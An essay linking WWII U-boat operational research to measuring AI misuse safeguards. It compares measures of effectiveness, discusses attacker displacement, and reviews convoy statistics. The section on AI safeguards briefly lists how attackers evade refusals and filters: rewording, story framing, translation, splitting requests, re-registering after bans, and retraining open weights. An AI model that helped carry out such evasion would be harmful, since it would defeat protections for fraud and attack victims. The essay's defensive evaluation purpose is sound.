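# Measuring AI misuse safeguards against attackers who adapt: methods from the analysis of the U-boat war

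## The U-boat war, its analysts and today's AI safeguards

A misuse safeguard is anything that stops or detects harmful use of an AI model. Companies that run AI models train them to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, monitor accounts, and ban some users. It is difficult to measure how well these safeguards work because some of the people they obstruct, called adaptive attackers, study them and change their methods. A success rate measured before such a change may be a poor guide to how well a safeguard works in the weeks after it.

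Allied scientists faced a similar measurement problem between 1941 and 1945. Germany was trying to cut the shipping that supplied Britain, mainly with submarines, and the scientists had to judge which defences were saving ships while the submarine crews kept changing their tactics. *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), a confidential report for the US Navy by two of the American analysts, Sternhell and Thorndike, sets out the statistics of the campaign. The Navy later declassified it. Evaluators of AI safeguards can borrow from the wartime methods and learn from the cases where those methods gave misleading results.

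### A surface vessel that could dive

The U-boat, the German submarine of this war, was a surface vessel that could dive for limited periods. Its diesel engines needed air, so under water it ran on batteries, which only the diesels could recharge. Walton, an independent scholar who has studied the British air campaign against U-boats, reports that the 500-ton type could travel 14,000 miles on the surface at 6 knots, or 2,800 at 17. Submerged, it could travel about 65 miles on one battery charge at 4 knots, but only 14 miles at 8. Merchant convoys usually crossed the Atlantic at 7 or 9 knots, so a submerged U-boat keeping pace with a slow one would have drained its batteries in roughly three hours. A group attack usually took 20 hours or more to assemble, so the boats had to spend most of that time on the surface.

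Aircraft could find them there. A surfaced U-boat would almost always see a ship before the ship saw it, but a plane could drop out of cloud with little warning. The crew's best response was to dive, which slowed the U-boat. Aircraft were therefore useful well before they could sink many U-boats. In November 1939 the British began flying light Moth aeroplanes around their coast without bombs. *Submerged Daylight Attacks on Independents*, the first chapter of the 1946 report, explains that these "scarecrows" had only to report U-boats and make them submerge.

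A convoy was a group of merchant ships sailing together, normally escorted by warships. The escorts carried depth charges, which explode under water, and Asdic, the British name for sonar, which locates submerged objects by the echo of a sound pulse. Aircraft carried radar, which uses radio waves in a similar way, to find surfaced U-boats in darkness or poor visibility. Because radar has to transmit, the Germans could fit U-boats with search receivers, which picked up the signal and warned the crew in time to dive. The contest between radar and search receivers was closest in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed to reach the Atlantic from their French bases.

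Both sides also read each other's radio messages. According to Walton, the Allies could decipher most of the traffic that the Germans enciphered with their Enigma machine, except during most of 1942 and for short periods in 1943. The Germans broke the Allied convoy cipher early in 1942 and by July were reading 80 per cent of the messages sent in it. Sternhell and Thorndike say in their preface that they do not describe the work of naval intelligence in any detail. Where their report credits a fall in losses to skilful routing of convoys, as it does for November 1941, its statistics do not separate the effect of the routing from that of the intelligence behind it.

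### The analysts

The British called the new work operational research. Its purpose, in a definition Walton quotes, was to give those in charge "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control". The physicist Patrick Blackett brought it to the U-boat war. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), dates his appointment as scientific adviser to the head of RAF Coastal Command, which protected shipping, to March 1941. In June the command formed an Operational Research Section under him. The section never had more than about 25 members, six of whom were or later became Fellows of the Royal Society. It declined to take on routine statistics, which went to a separate small office. Its early findings often contradicted air force doctrine.

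Some of the section's most useful work concerned faults on the British side. In 1941, Walton reports, aircraft sent to protect distant convoys failed to meet them nearly 80 per cent of the time. The section introduced better search patterns and pressed for the use of navigational aids that crews had neglected. It also found that the bottom 15 per cent of each class of radar operators never detected a U-boat, and recommended tests to remove weak operators during training. U-boat commanders could not undo these improvements by changing tactics, and such gains last longer than those that depend on the enemy's habits. An evaluator who finds a filter failing because of a software error has a similar opportunity to make a longer-lasting improvement.

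Blackett left Coastal Command in January 1942 to direct a new department of naval operational research at the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy. Another physicist, E. J. Williams, succeeded him. Around that time, according to the Air Ministry's history, one of Blackett's papers also inspired the US Navy to set up its own analytical group.

In March 1942, while U-boats were torpedoing ships by the hundred off the American east coast, Captain Wilder Baker of the Atlantic Fleet's antisubmarine unit asked Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to bring scientists together to study the problem, according to CNA, the research organisation that grew out of their group. The Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945) adds that the group began in April as Research Group H and later became the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group,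 or ASWORG. Within a month Morse had seven scientists. He wanted to send some of them to the bases that hunted submarines. Baker resisted at first but then agreed, and five had gone by July. The scientists could use their theory to recommend how high aircraft should fly and how far apart, but only if they knew the distance at which crews actually spotted U-boats. "We believed our theory, we didn't believe the reports, and we wanted more data," Morse recalled in CNA's account.

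### Seven periods of measure and countermeasure

Sternhell and Thorndike divided the war into seven periods of fairly uniform U-boat tactics rather than by calendar year. They set the boundaries at the approximate dates when a majority of the boats had changed their method, which gave periods of nine to eleven months. The table draws on *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II*, the chapter that closes the report's history. The table's counts are worldwide and include Italian and Japanese submarines.

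| Period | U-boat tactic | Allied response | Merchant ships lost to U-boats | U-boats lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sept 1939 – June 1940 | Submerged attacks by day, mostly on ships sailing alone | Convoys; escorts with Asdic | 256 | 32 |
| 2. July 1940 – Mar 1941 | Single boats attack convoys at night, on the surface | Escort groups, dispersed routes, first radar | 379 | 28 |
| 3. Apr – Dec 1941 | First wolf packs, in which several boats gather on one convoy; move west and south | Escort for the whole crossing | 325 | 42 |
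| 4. Jan – Sept 1942 | Attacks on unescorted ships off the Americas | Coastal convoys, air patrols | 878 | 76 |
| 5. Oct 1942 – June 1943 | Large packs in mid-Atlantic, beyond air cover | Very-long-range aircraft, escort carriers, improved radar | 603 | 180 |
| 6. July 1943 – May 1944 | Dispersal, failed returns to the convoy routes, then maximum submergence | Air attack from shore and from carriers | 192 | 252 |
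| 7. June 1944 – Apr 1945 | Boats with a snorkel lie submerged near the British coast | Surface escorts hunt inshore | 117 | 269 |

Maximum submergence was the German order for U-boats to stay underwater as much as possible when crossing dangerous waters, which was safer but much slower. The snorkel, an air mast, let a boat run its diesels just below the surface.

The change from the first period to the second shows how a sound defence can lose its value without getting any worse. Asdic surprised the Germans. In the first ten months, about six U-boats were at sea in the Atlantic at any time, and the Allies were destroying two a month, a rate Germany could not sustain. The U-boats answered by attacking on the surface at night, when a low hull was hard to see and, as *Night Surfaced Attacks on Convoys*, the report's second chapter, notes, hard to detect by Asdic. In October 1940 they sank 62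 ships and lost one boat in the Atlantic. Asdic could still find a submerged submarine as well as it had in the spring, so a trial against one that October would have revealed no problem.

In the fourth period the U-boats also changed their location. *Heavy Sinkings on East Coast of United States*, the fourth chapter, gives the losses by naval district. In March 1942 U-boats sank over 150,000 tons of shipping in the Eastern Sea Frontier, which covered much of the US Atlantic coast. The Navy started coastal convoys there in mid-May, and losses for that month were 23,000 tons. The convoys ran for only half the month and can hardly account for the whole drop. In the neighbouring Gulf Sea Frontier, about four U-boats sank 41 ships in May, 220,000 tons in all, the most in any area in any month of the war. Losses across the whole American zone reached their peak even as they fell in the Eastern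 Sea Frontier.

This kind of move, to another method, target or place in response to a defence, is called displacement. The convoys still helped despite it. When the Navy extended them through the Gulf and the Caribbean in July, losses in the whole American zone fell to less than half of June's. Losses rose again in August, when more than half were in the Caribbean, but by the autumn the U-boats had left for the mid-Atlantic.

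Some turns in the table were not responses to a countermeasure. The fall of France in June 1940 gave the U-boats bases on the Bay of Biscay and kept British warships and aircraft at home to guard against invasion. Germany's attack on Russia a year later freed many of those ships and aircraft. Meanwhile, German shipyards increased the fleet of ocean-going U-boats from 22 in July 1940 to 350 in October 1942. A comparison of losses before and after a new defence therefore also reflects changes in the U-boat fleet and the strategic situation.

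Sternhell and Thorndike drew one general conclusion, that each side kept finding answers to the other's new weapons, equipment and tactics. No other finding about the campaign, they wrote, "retains its validity for very long". They warned against using their history to predict the future of antisubmarine warfare. The principles they had derived applied strictly to the war they came from, but they considered their methods of evaluation "of more general interest". The best setting for a depth charge has no bearing on an AI model, but the way an analyst found out that a setting was wrong may be relevant.

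### Safeguards on an AI model

AI safeguards work in layers. Suppose a company runs a model on its own computers, and someone asks the model for help writing malicious software. The company may already have checked who the person is, and may reserve some capabilities for customers it has verified. A filter, often a smaller model trained for the purpose, examines the request and can block it. If the request passes, the main model may refuse it, because its developers trained it to refuse such requests. A second filter can check the answer before the user sees all of it. Later, the company monitors accounts for patterns across many conversations that no single message would reveal, and it can ban the person's account.

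Each layer misses some misuse and blocks or flags some legitimate uses, which are called false positives. For example, a security engineer analysing malicious software may ask much the same questions as someone who wants to spread it. Wartime escorts also had false positives, and dropped a great many depth charges on wrecks and whales. The layers also depend on the company's control of the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy without filters, monitoring or bans, and can retrain it to weaken its refusals.

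People attack these safeguards for different reasons and with different resources. Many are curious or enjoy the contest, and only want to prove they can beat the model. Researchers and hired testers look for weaknesses so they can report them. Criminals want working help with fraud or intrusion, and will weigh the trouble of getting it against the trouble of doing without. A few people may want help with something far worse, such as a biological weapon, and some attackers have a state's money and staff. A safeguard that stops nearly everyone who is merely curious may do little against attackers backed by a state, so a single percentage of attackers stopped can hide the cases that matter.

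What these people learn depends on how the safeguard responds. An attacker who is refused finds out within seconds and loses almost nothing. They learn only that one wording of one request failed, and can then reword the request, place it inside a story, translate it, or divide it into harmless-looking parts and combine the answers. If a message from the filter looks different from a refusal by the model, the attacker also learns which layer to work on. A visible block alerts the attacker to the defence, much as a radar transmission alerted a U-boat with a search receiver.

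Attackers learn less from bans, because a ban may come days after the offence and any of many conversations could have caused it. They do lose the account. Some then stop, while others register again under new details, ask for less at a time, or switch to another company's model. Attackers can also copy a published bypass, meaning any method that obtains harmful help despite a safeguard, without having the skill that was needed to find it.

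In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the British government's AI Security Institute expects that new methods of evasion will appear after a model's release and that more people will try them. The paper summarises an example "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, which the institute wrote with outside researchers. Testers playing the attacker first estimate how much effort it takes to get round each part of the safeguards, then combine the estimates. The developer uses the result in a model of how far such obstacles would dissuade real misusers, and keeps testing after release, for instance by paying outsiders to report bypasses. The developer is hypothetical, so the paper illustrates the argument but contains no measurement of a safeguard in use.

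The comparison with U-boats has limits. A single command directed the U-boats by radio and could change the whole fleet's tactics with one order, whereas people who misuse AI have no common command and change their tactics at different speeds. A bigger problem for the evaluator is that a fraud or an intrusion seldom comes with a record of whether an AI model helped, while both sides in the U-boat war could eventually count the merchant ships sunk. A company also does not know the prevalence of misuse, which is the true share of its users or conversations that are harmful, because it sees only the misuse that its own safeguards detect.

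In both settings, though, the evaluator has to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents once attackers have responded to it. The most common kind of evidence, a static test, does not measure this. It gives the model a fixed set of harmful requests, written before anyone had seen the safeguard, and yields an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful help. Real attackers who fail at first may spend more time, skill or money until they find a bypass. They may also give up, which is the result the company wants, or take the same request to a competitor's model. Those last two outcomes look the same in the company's own records, just as an officer who saw only the Eastern Sea Frontier's figures for May 1942 could not have known about the 41 ships in the Gulf.

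## Choosing a measure tied to the harm

### Guns and nets on merchant ships

Early in the war, enemy aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the British began fitting some ships with anti-aircraft guns. The guns were expensive, and other places needed them too. Their crews had little training and rarely hit anything. *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), a textbook drawn mainly from the American group's work, describes an argument over the guns that lasted nearly a year.

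Analysts found that the gunners had shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which by itself hardly justified the cost of installing the guns. Because the guns were meant to protect ships, the analysts compared what happened to ships that fired with what happened to ships that had no gun or did not use it. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* (2018), a post on naval history, reports that in level bombing attacks a ship's chance of being sunk was 25 per cent if it did not fire and 10 per cent if it did. Dive-bombing attacks gave similar results. Morse and Kimball judged that the guns were more than worth their cost if they cut the chance of sinking by more than half.

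Surprise may explain part of the difference, because some crews probably failed to fire when a plane surprised them, and a pilot who achieves surprise can also aim better. Even so, the comparison addressed the right question. The share of planes shot down and the share of ships sunk are both measures of effectiveness, the wartime analysts' term for a countable quantity that shows how well an operation serves its purpose. The two measures supported opposite decisions because the guns protected ships mostly by spoiling the pilots' aim. An AI safeguard can similarly help by making misuse slower and less reliable for people the company never catches.

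Not every defence did well when analysts counted the ships it saved. Merchant ships could also hang nets from booms to stop torpedoes. The nets could stop about 85 per cent of Germany's electric torpedoes that hit them, but only 20 per cent of its air-driven ones. U-boats carried about 60 electric torpedoes for every 40 air-driven ones, and the nets covered three-quarters of the ship, so analysts expected them to stop 44 per cent of all torpedoes.

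The Allies fitted nearly 600 ships with nets before they had enough experience to check whether the nets were worth fitting. By then U-boats had torpedoed 25 of these ships. Twelve of them did not have their nets out and ten did. From those ten, the analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three to four ships with their cargoes. The nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, not counting maintenance, and the analysts advised against fitting more. The 44 per cent may have been a fair estimate for a net in the water, but most of the fitted ships were never torpedoed, and about half of those that were had no net in the water.

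### Hunting U-boats or escorting ships

In the First World War, navies debated whether warships should hunt U-boats or escort convoys. *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) treats this as a dispute over measures. A navy that wants to sink as many U-boats as possible should hunt, and one that wants to save as many merchant ships as possible should escort. Thomas Edison, who studied the problem for the US Navy during that war, concluded that sinking submarines was only one way to save merchant ships. According to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*, he used statistics on submarine activity to plan better ship movements, but his work seems to have had little lasting effect on the Navy.

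*Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, the second part of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, defines the aim of antisubmarine warfare as keeping the oceans usable for the operations that would defeat the enemy. Sinking every submarine would achieve this, but the Allies never had the forces to do so, and even their very effective campaign only checked the growth of the U-boat fleet. The chief effect of patrols over busy shipping lanes may have been to drive U-boats to places where they met fewer ships, although the patrols appeared to be there to sink them. This effect stayed valuable even if the patrols sank almost no U-boats. An officer who judged such a patrol by its sinkings might have cancelled it while it was working well, and the U-boats could then have come back.

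Sinking U-boats still mattered, and to compare it with other kinds of success, the analysts converted each sinking into the number of merchant ships the U-boat would otherwise have gone on to sink. In an example from *Antisubmarine Measures and Their Effectiveness*, a submarine normally makes ten patrols and sinks two ships on each. Sinking it saves ten ships rather than twenty, because on average it is about halfway through its career. Morse and Kimball instead credited each sinking with the full eight ships a U-boat would sink in a life of about ten months on patrol, at 0.8 ships a month. The full figure is right if a boat faces the same risk every month however long it has served, because a veteran can then expect as many more months as a new boat. Halving is right if boats have careers of a fixed length.

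Morse and Kimball also checked the estimate of eight ships against the time Germany needed to replace a U-boat. In 1942 the limiting factor was crew training, which took about six months, so each U-boat sunk deprived Germany of about six submarine-months. They equated this with six ships, although at 0.8 ships per submarine-month it is nearer five. That was close enough to eight for a first comparison of different tactics.

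### Four uses for an aircraft

By counting ships saved, the analysts could compare three different uses of the same aircraft: escorting convoys, patrolling the Bay of Biscay for U-boats in transit, and bombing the U-boats' French bases. The figures below are for the second half of 1942. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, which lasted about ten hours on these missions. The third column follows Morse and Kimball, and the last shows McCue's recalculation using Sternhell and Thorndike's figures for U-boats.

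| Mission | How the estimate works | Ships saved per 100 sorties (Morse and Kimball) | Ships saved per 100 sorties (Sternhell and Thorndike's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escort of threatened convoys | Losses of threatened convoys with and without air escort | 30 | 30 |
| Patrol of the Bay of Biscay | Half a U-boat sunk, plus one U-boat month of delay | 5 | 10 |
| Unselective escort of convoys | One-tenth of 30, because convoys were under threat about a tenth of the time | 3 | 3 |
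| Bombing of ports | 15 U-boat months lost to damage from 1,100 sorties | 1 | 2 |

The last two columns differ because Sternhell and Thorndike credited a U-boat with sinking 1.6 merchant ships per month at sea, twice Morse and Kimball's 0.8. McCue suggests that Morse and Kimball may have used a rate per month of a boat's life, including time in port, as the rate per month at sea. U-boats spent about half their time at sea, which would account for the factor of two. Postwar records indicate a rate of about one ship per month at sea.

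The correction doubles the value of both the Bay patrol and the port bombing, since both calculations convert lost U-boat time into ships saved. The patrol therefore remains about five times as productive as the bombing, whatever the true figure is. The estimates for escort don't use the conversion, because they come from the convoys' losses. Doubling raises the patrol's value from 5 to 10, still well below 30, and the bombing's from 1 to 2, still below 3, so the order stays the same.

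Morse and Kimball advised treating two alternatives as equivalent unless they differed by a factor of about three, because the estimates were very rough and left out matters such as morale. By that rule, patrol and unselective escort are equivalent on Morse and Kimball's own figures (5 to 3) but not on Sternhell and Thorndike's (10 to 3). The advantage of escorting threatened convoys is large enough to count on either set of figures.

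A separate calculation by Blackett gives nearly the same result for escort. Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) reports that 147 sorties by Liberator bombers over 38 days saved about 1.1 ships a day, or one ship for every 3.5 sorties, which is about 29 per 100. The two estimates may draw on some of the same flights, which would make their agreement weaker support. Blackett's figures also show how much the choice of measure matters. A Liberator lasted 45 sorties on average and would save about 13 ships in that time. There were 43 attacks in the 147 sorties, and about 8 per cent of attacks typically sank the U-boat, so the same aircraft would sink only about one U-boat over its 45 sorties.

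There were only so many threatened convoys to protect, so the analysts did not conclude that every aircraft should escort them. Morse and Kimball thought a very small force should only escort these convoys, while a somewhat larger one should probably spend part of its effort in the Bay. They added that bombers could be borrowed from other work for an occasional raid on the ports but could not serve as escorts or patrol aircraft. Neither set of figures allows for aircraft lost, and McCue expects that counting these losses would make bombing the ports look even worse.

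McCue also compared the labour on each side. Counting maintenance, the Allies spent about 78,000 man-hours on Bay patrols for each U-boat they sank there in 1942 and 1943, while a U-boat took between 250,000 and 800,000 man-hours to build. The patrols therefore clearly took less labour than the Germans had put into the U-boats they lost. But escorting threatened convoys might still have been a better use of the same aircraft, and the only way to tell would be to compare how many ships each use saved.

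### Matching the measure to the decision

The number of merchant ships saved was the right measure for dividing aircraft among missions, but it would have been a poor one for choosing a radar setting or deciding when to invade France. McCue therefore sets out a separate measure for each level of decision.

| Level | Example from the war | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grand strategy | Unconditional surrender | Time until victory in Europe |
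| Strategy | Landing an army in occupied France | Time until the Normandy landings |
| Operation | Supplying Britain by sea | Tonnage of goods that arrives |
| Tactic | Protecting a convoy from attack | Exchange rate |
| Tactic | Searching the Bay of Biscay from the air | Sweep rate multiplied by the chance of sinking a U-boat once sighted |

The sweep rate is the area of sea that an aircraft in effect searches in an hour. An officer can use it to compare two radars, because a better radar should find more U-boats in the same flying time.

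The German order for maximum submergence shows the danger of using a measure at the wrong level. The order was very effective at protecting U-boats in the Bay, but McCue judges that it was counterproductive for sinking ships, because boats travelling slowly under water arrived late at the convoy routes. A German officer who counted only losses in the Bay would have approved of it. McCue calls this kind of mistake the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

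Analysts can also choose too ambitious a question. McCue describes study groups that kept replacing their question with a more important one until they had no time left to answer the original. One manager used to mock them by asking, "Why is there air?" The opposite fault may be more common. *How the Choice of Measures of Effectiveness Constrains Operational Analysis* is largely a collection of its author's own mistakes, and the author had more often put too little effort into choosing measures than too much.

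### The exchange rate and attackers who leave

The exchange rate in McCue's table is the number of U-boats sunk by convoy escorts for each convoyed merchant ship sunk. It includes U-boats sunk by aircraft, since planes and escort ships worked together. McCue calculated it from postwar records and found that it trended steadily upward, from about 0.2 in January 1942 (one U-boat for every five merchant ships) to about 0.8 in January 1944 (four for every five). July 1942 and May 1943 were well above the trend. Both months came just after new radars had gone into service over the Bay, and McCue suspects that the convoy escorts were receiving them by then.

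The measure is a reasonable guide to how well escorts fought, but a less reliable guide to how much shipping they saved. Morse and Kimball found that in the attacks of 1941 and 1942, losses on both sides rose roughly in proportion to the number of U-boats in the pack. By doubling a pack, the Germans could expect to sink twice as many ships and lose twice as many boats, which would leave the exchange rate unchanged. The measure also leaves out ships sailing alone, so it misses most of the destruction off the American coast in 1942.

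The exchange rate becomes unreliable when attackers withdraw. Suppose that in a quiet month U-boats sink two convoyed ships and escorts sink one U-boat, for an exchange rate of 0.5. One more ship lost would make it 0.33, and one fewer would make it 1. If the U-boats sink no ships, the rate is undefined because the calculation divides by zero, even though such a month is the safest possible for the convoys. McCue's series has gaps in quiet months because loss data were not available when U-boats sank fewer than four convoyed ships. Sinkings were this low because the defence was succeeding. According to Morse and Kimball, larger and better-protected convoys raised the exchange rate until attacks in the North Atlantic were no longer worthwhile, and the U-boats went elsewhere.

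McCue gives a more recent example of defenders misreading a withdrawal. The US Customs Service flew a radar balloon on the Mexican border, the first of a planned chain of six, to detect aircraft carrying drugs. It detected none. Smugglers had switched to ground vehicles and freight containers, and a critic in Washington took this as proof that the balloons were pointless. McCue replies that the balloon may have forced the smugglers to give up their preferred method and spend more time or money. A better measure was how much of the drug supply failed to arrive. The critic had treated an opponent as if it were a natural phenomenon that does not respond, a mistake McCue calls the solitaire fallacy.

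### Measures for AI safeguards

A company that runs an AI model can also measure its safeguards at several levels. The easiest measures to collect describe the safeguards' own activity, and the hardest describe what happens to victims. In the table below, a harmful project is a complete piece of misuse, such as a working fraud campaign, and may take hundreds of requests.

| Measure | What it can support | How attackers can move it with no change in harm |
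|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | Checking that a filter is running; planning staff for reviews and appeals | Repeating a refused request fifty times raises the count; splitting it into harmless-looking parts lowers it |
| Accounts banned | Judging how quickly the company acts on misuse it has found | One person opening ten accounts can raise the count tenfold; several people sharing one account lower it |
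| Attack success rate | Comparing two versions of a safeguard against the same attacks | Sending many cheap attempts lowers the share that succeed, though one success may be enough |
| Attacker effort | Estimating which attackers are likely to give up | Automating the search raises the number of attempts per bypass, while the same projects go ahead |
| Harmful projects completed | Deciding whether a safeguard prevents the misuse it was built for | Finishing the work on another company's model lowers this company's count but not the total |
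| Harm done | Judging safeguards together with defences outside the company, such as bank fraud checks | Choosing victims who seldom report lowers the recorded harm but not the real harm |

Counting blocked requests is like counting the planes that merchant ships shot down. A safeguard can block few requests because it is working and attackers have given up, or many because it is failing and attackers keep trying until they succeed. The count alone is therefore not enough reason to keep or remove a filter.

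Bans look more like U-boats sunk, and the wartime conversion shows why they are hard to value. Germany lost months of crew training along with each sunk U-boat, whereas a banned person may need only a new email address to return. Suppose an attacker completes two frauds a month with a model's help and takes three days to get a new account working. The ban then prevents about a fifth of a fraud. If it instead permanently stops an attacker who would have continued for another year, it prevents 24. A thousand bans could therefore prevent 200 frauds or 24,000, depending on whether the people come back. A company that wants to know what its bans achieve would learn more from a rough estimate of how many people return, and how soon, than from a more exact count of bans.

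Attack success rate, like the 44 per cent expected of the torpedo nets, can be accurate under test conditions and still mislead about protection in use, for instance if some of the company's products do not run the filter. In live traffic, the rate also depends on how often people try. An attacker who gets one useful answer has a success rate of 10 per cent if it took ten attempts and 0.1 per cent if it took a thousand, though the harm may be the same.

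Counting completed projects avoids this problem but gives a clumsy scam the same weight as an intrusion into a hospital. British naval analysts faced a similar problem when studying damage to cruisers. Bombs caused more than half of the casualties, meaning ships sunk or damaged. But when the analysts measured the months each ship was out of service, counting a sunk ship as 36 months, they found that a torpedo hit was about three times as serious as a bomb hit. Morse and Kimball report that the findings favoured better underwater protection for new cruisers, even if that meant less armour above the waterline. An evaluator could similarly weight AI-assisted frauds by money lost. Weighing fraud against a biological attack is far harder, so reporting the two separately is probably better.

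Combining all six measures into one safety score could mislead. McCue warns that such scores rest on weights that somebody has to invent. Adding the parts together can also hide a failure. For example, a formula in a sonar textbook adds the quality of the equipment to the quality of the water, so a sonar set that does not work would still earn a respectable total in good water. An AI service with quick bans and a low attack success rate could likewise score well while a published bypass lets anyone through.

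The choice of measure therefore depends on the decision. An engineer choosing between two filters can reasonably use attack success rate if both filters face the same attacks and the testers are free to adapt to each one. Executives deciding whether to offer a risky capability to every customer need an estimate of completed harmful projects, including those that attackers would move to other models. That estimate will be rough, so Morse and Kimball's factor of three is a sensible precaution. If one safeguard appears to prevent 40 harmful projects a year and another 60, the company should treat them as tied and choose on other grounds, such as the number of legitimate users each one blocks.

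## Comparing like with like: convoys, escorts and depth charges

To say how many ships a defence saved, an analyst has to estimate how many would have sunk without it. An experiment could have settled this, but no navy would have sent half its convoys to sea without escorts, so the analysts used the records of past voyages. They looked for groups of convoys that differed in the defence under study but were otherwise as similar as possible. Often the groups also differed in some other way, such as speed or route, that could explain the difference in losses, a problem statisticians call confounding. The analysts dealt with this by narrowing the comparison, or by working out whether the remaining differences made a defence look better or worse than it was.

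### Forty ships or sixty

In 1942 the Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It regarded about 40 merchant ships as the best size and did not permit more than 60. Its rule for escorts was three warships, plus one for every ten merchant ships. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, which quotes Blackett's own account, he thought the rule contradicted the belief because it gave large convoys fewer escorts per ship. Three convoys of 20 ships would have five escorts each, or 15 in all, while one convoy of 60 would have only nine.

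According to McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War* (2013), Blackett was assigned to analyse how well warships and aircraft protected convoys, not to study convoy size. His group divided two years of records at 40 ships. The smaller convoys averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 per cent of them, while the larger ones averaged 54 and lost 1.1 per cent. That is about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one. If every convoy had lost 0.8 ships, the larger ones would have lost 1.5 per cent, so chance or some other advantage probably helped them as well.

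The American analysts found a similar pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, the tenth chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, describes a study of 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column of the table below is a rough calculation from the midpoint of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate risk to each ship |
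|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

The table leaves out stragglers, the ships that fell behind their convoy. U-boats sank 160 ships in all, or 1.4 per convoy, so stragglers presumably account for about 50 of them. If large convoys produced far more stragglers, the table would make large convoys look safer than they were. The analysts checked and found the effect was small, probably because most stragglers had engine trouble, which doesn't depend on convoy size.

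The pattern does not extend to very small convoys. American submarines sank 0.23 ships for each Japanese merchant ship sailing alone, 0.71 per convoy of five and 1.07 per convoy of ten. At these sizes, a bigger convoy gives the attacker more targets. In convoys of more than about 15 ships, a U-boat that reached a firing position had more targets than it could attack.

### Ships fill an area, escorts guard its edge

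Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist larger convoys, so his group spent several weeks collecting more evidence, including the accounts of captured U-boat crews. They divided a ship's risk into three chances: that a U-boat would sight the convoy, that it would get past the escorts, and that it would then sink that ship. The first was nearly the same for large and small convoys. The second depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. Once inside, a U-boat sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, so each ship was safer in a larger convoy.

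The geometry helps with the second of these chances. If ships keep the same spacing and the convoy keeps its shape, the area grows in proportion to the number of ships, but the perimeter grows only as its square root. Doubling a convoy from 40 ships to 80 multiplies the perimeter by about 1.4. Under the Admiralty's rule a 40-ship convoy had seven escorts, so an 80-ship convoy would need ten to have as many per mile of perimeter. Two separate convoys of 40 would need 14. The navy could use the four spare escorts elsewhere, or keep them with the large convoy and have 1.4 times as many escorts per mile as before.

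According to McCue, the statistics came first, and another analyst provided this explanation later. Blackett tested his conclusion by asking himself what size of convoy he would want his children to cross the Atlantic in.

The American figures support his conclusion better than they support the geometry. The largest convoys in the table had about three times as many ships as the smallest and almost the same number of escorts, so they had about 40 per cent fewer escorts per mile of perimeter. According to the geometry, more U-boats should have got through, yet losses per convoy hardly rose. The sample may have been too small to show the difference. Ships were sunk on only about 50 convoy-days, divided among three groups, and Sternhell and Thorndike acknowledged that their statistics on convoy size were not conclusive.

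### Speed, route and wolf packs

Speed probably does not explain the advantage of large convoys between August 1942 and January 1943, because fast and slow convoys were similar in size. The four main series of North Atlantic convoys each averaged between 36 and 41 ships per convoy, whether they sailed at 7 knots or 9½.

The effect of speed itself was harder to measure. Eastbound, slow convoys lost 4.6 per cent of their ships and fast ones lost 1.3 per cent. Westbound, slow convoys lost 3.7 per cent and fast ones 3.2 per cent, which suggests that speed made little difference on that route. The analysts plotted the routes and found that westbound convoys had sailed 200 to 400 miles further south in mid-ocean, where they had less air cover. Aircraft had made 40 attacks on U-boats around eastbound convoys and only five around westbound ones. The analysts suggested that aircraft kept U-boats submerged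 for much of the time, so even an extra 2½ knots was enough for a convoy to escape them.

To compare like with like, the analysts then left out convoys that had spent most of the mid-ocean crossing on southerly routes. On the northerly routes, U-boats sighted 68 per cent of slow convoys and the same share of fast ones, but sank 1.9 ships per slow convoy and 1.3 per fast one. Speed still helped, but much less than the eastbound figures alone had suggested.

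The timing of voyages may also have skewed the comparison. Blackett's records covered two years in which the size of the U-boat fleet changed greatly, and large convoys would have looked safe if more of them had sailed in quiet months. The Americans reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by studying one region over nine months.

Wolf packs made each sighting more dangerous, because one U-boat could now summon others. Sternhell and Thorndike estimated that grouping 30 ships into a convoy cut the number of contacts to a tenth, halved a U-boat's chance of reaching a firing position, and doubled the sinkings when it fired. Together these effects would cut losses to a tenth of those of ships sailing alone. In American waters in early 1942, the loss rate in convoy was actually a fifth of the rate for ships sailing alone, at 4 per cent a month against 20 per cent. To explain the difference, they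 suggested that each contact might have drawn in one extra U-boat on average, and they calculated that a pack of ten would have cancelled the convoy's advantage. That explanation is doubtful for those months, when U-boats off the Americas were mostly hunting unescorted ships. In the attacks the analysts studied on convoys of different sizes, however, the packs averaged between four and eight boats and did not grow steadily with convoy size.

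### More escorts and more aircraft

To measure the effect of escorts, the analysts counted ships sunk per U-boat in the pack during attacks in 1941 and 1942. The figure was 0.88 with one to four escorts, 0.75 with five to nine, and 0.34 with ten to fifteen. They estimated that each additional escort saved about 0.075 ships per U-boat. They did not believe that 16 escorts would give complete protection, as they would if that trend continued. They thought a strong escort might deter some commanders from attacking.

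Commanders tended to send more escorts where they expected more danger, so well-escorted convoys probably faced harder attacks, which would make the estimate of the escorts' benefit too low. The estimate also leaves out attacks that the escorts prevented by driving off a U-boat before the pack could gather. But if strong escorts were more common late in the period, some of the apparent benefit came from better radar and training.

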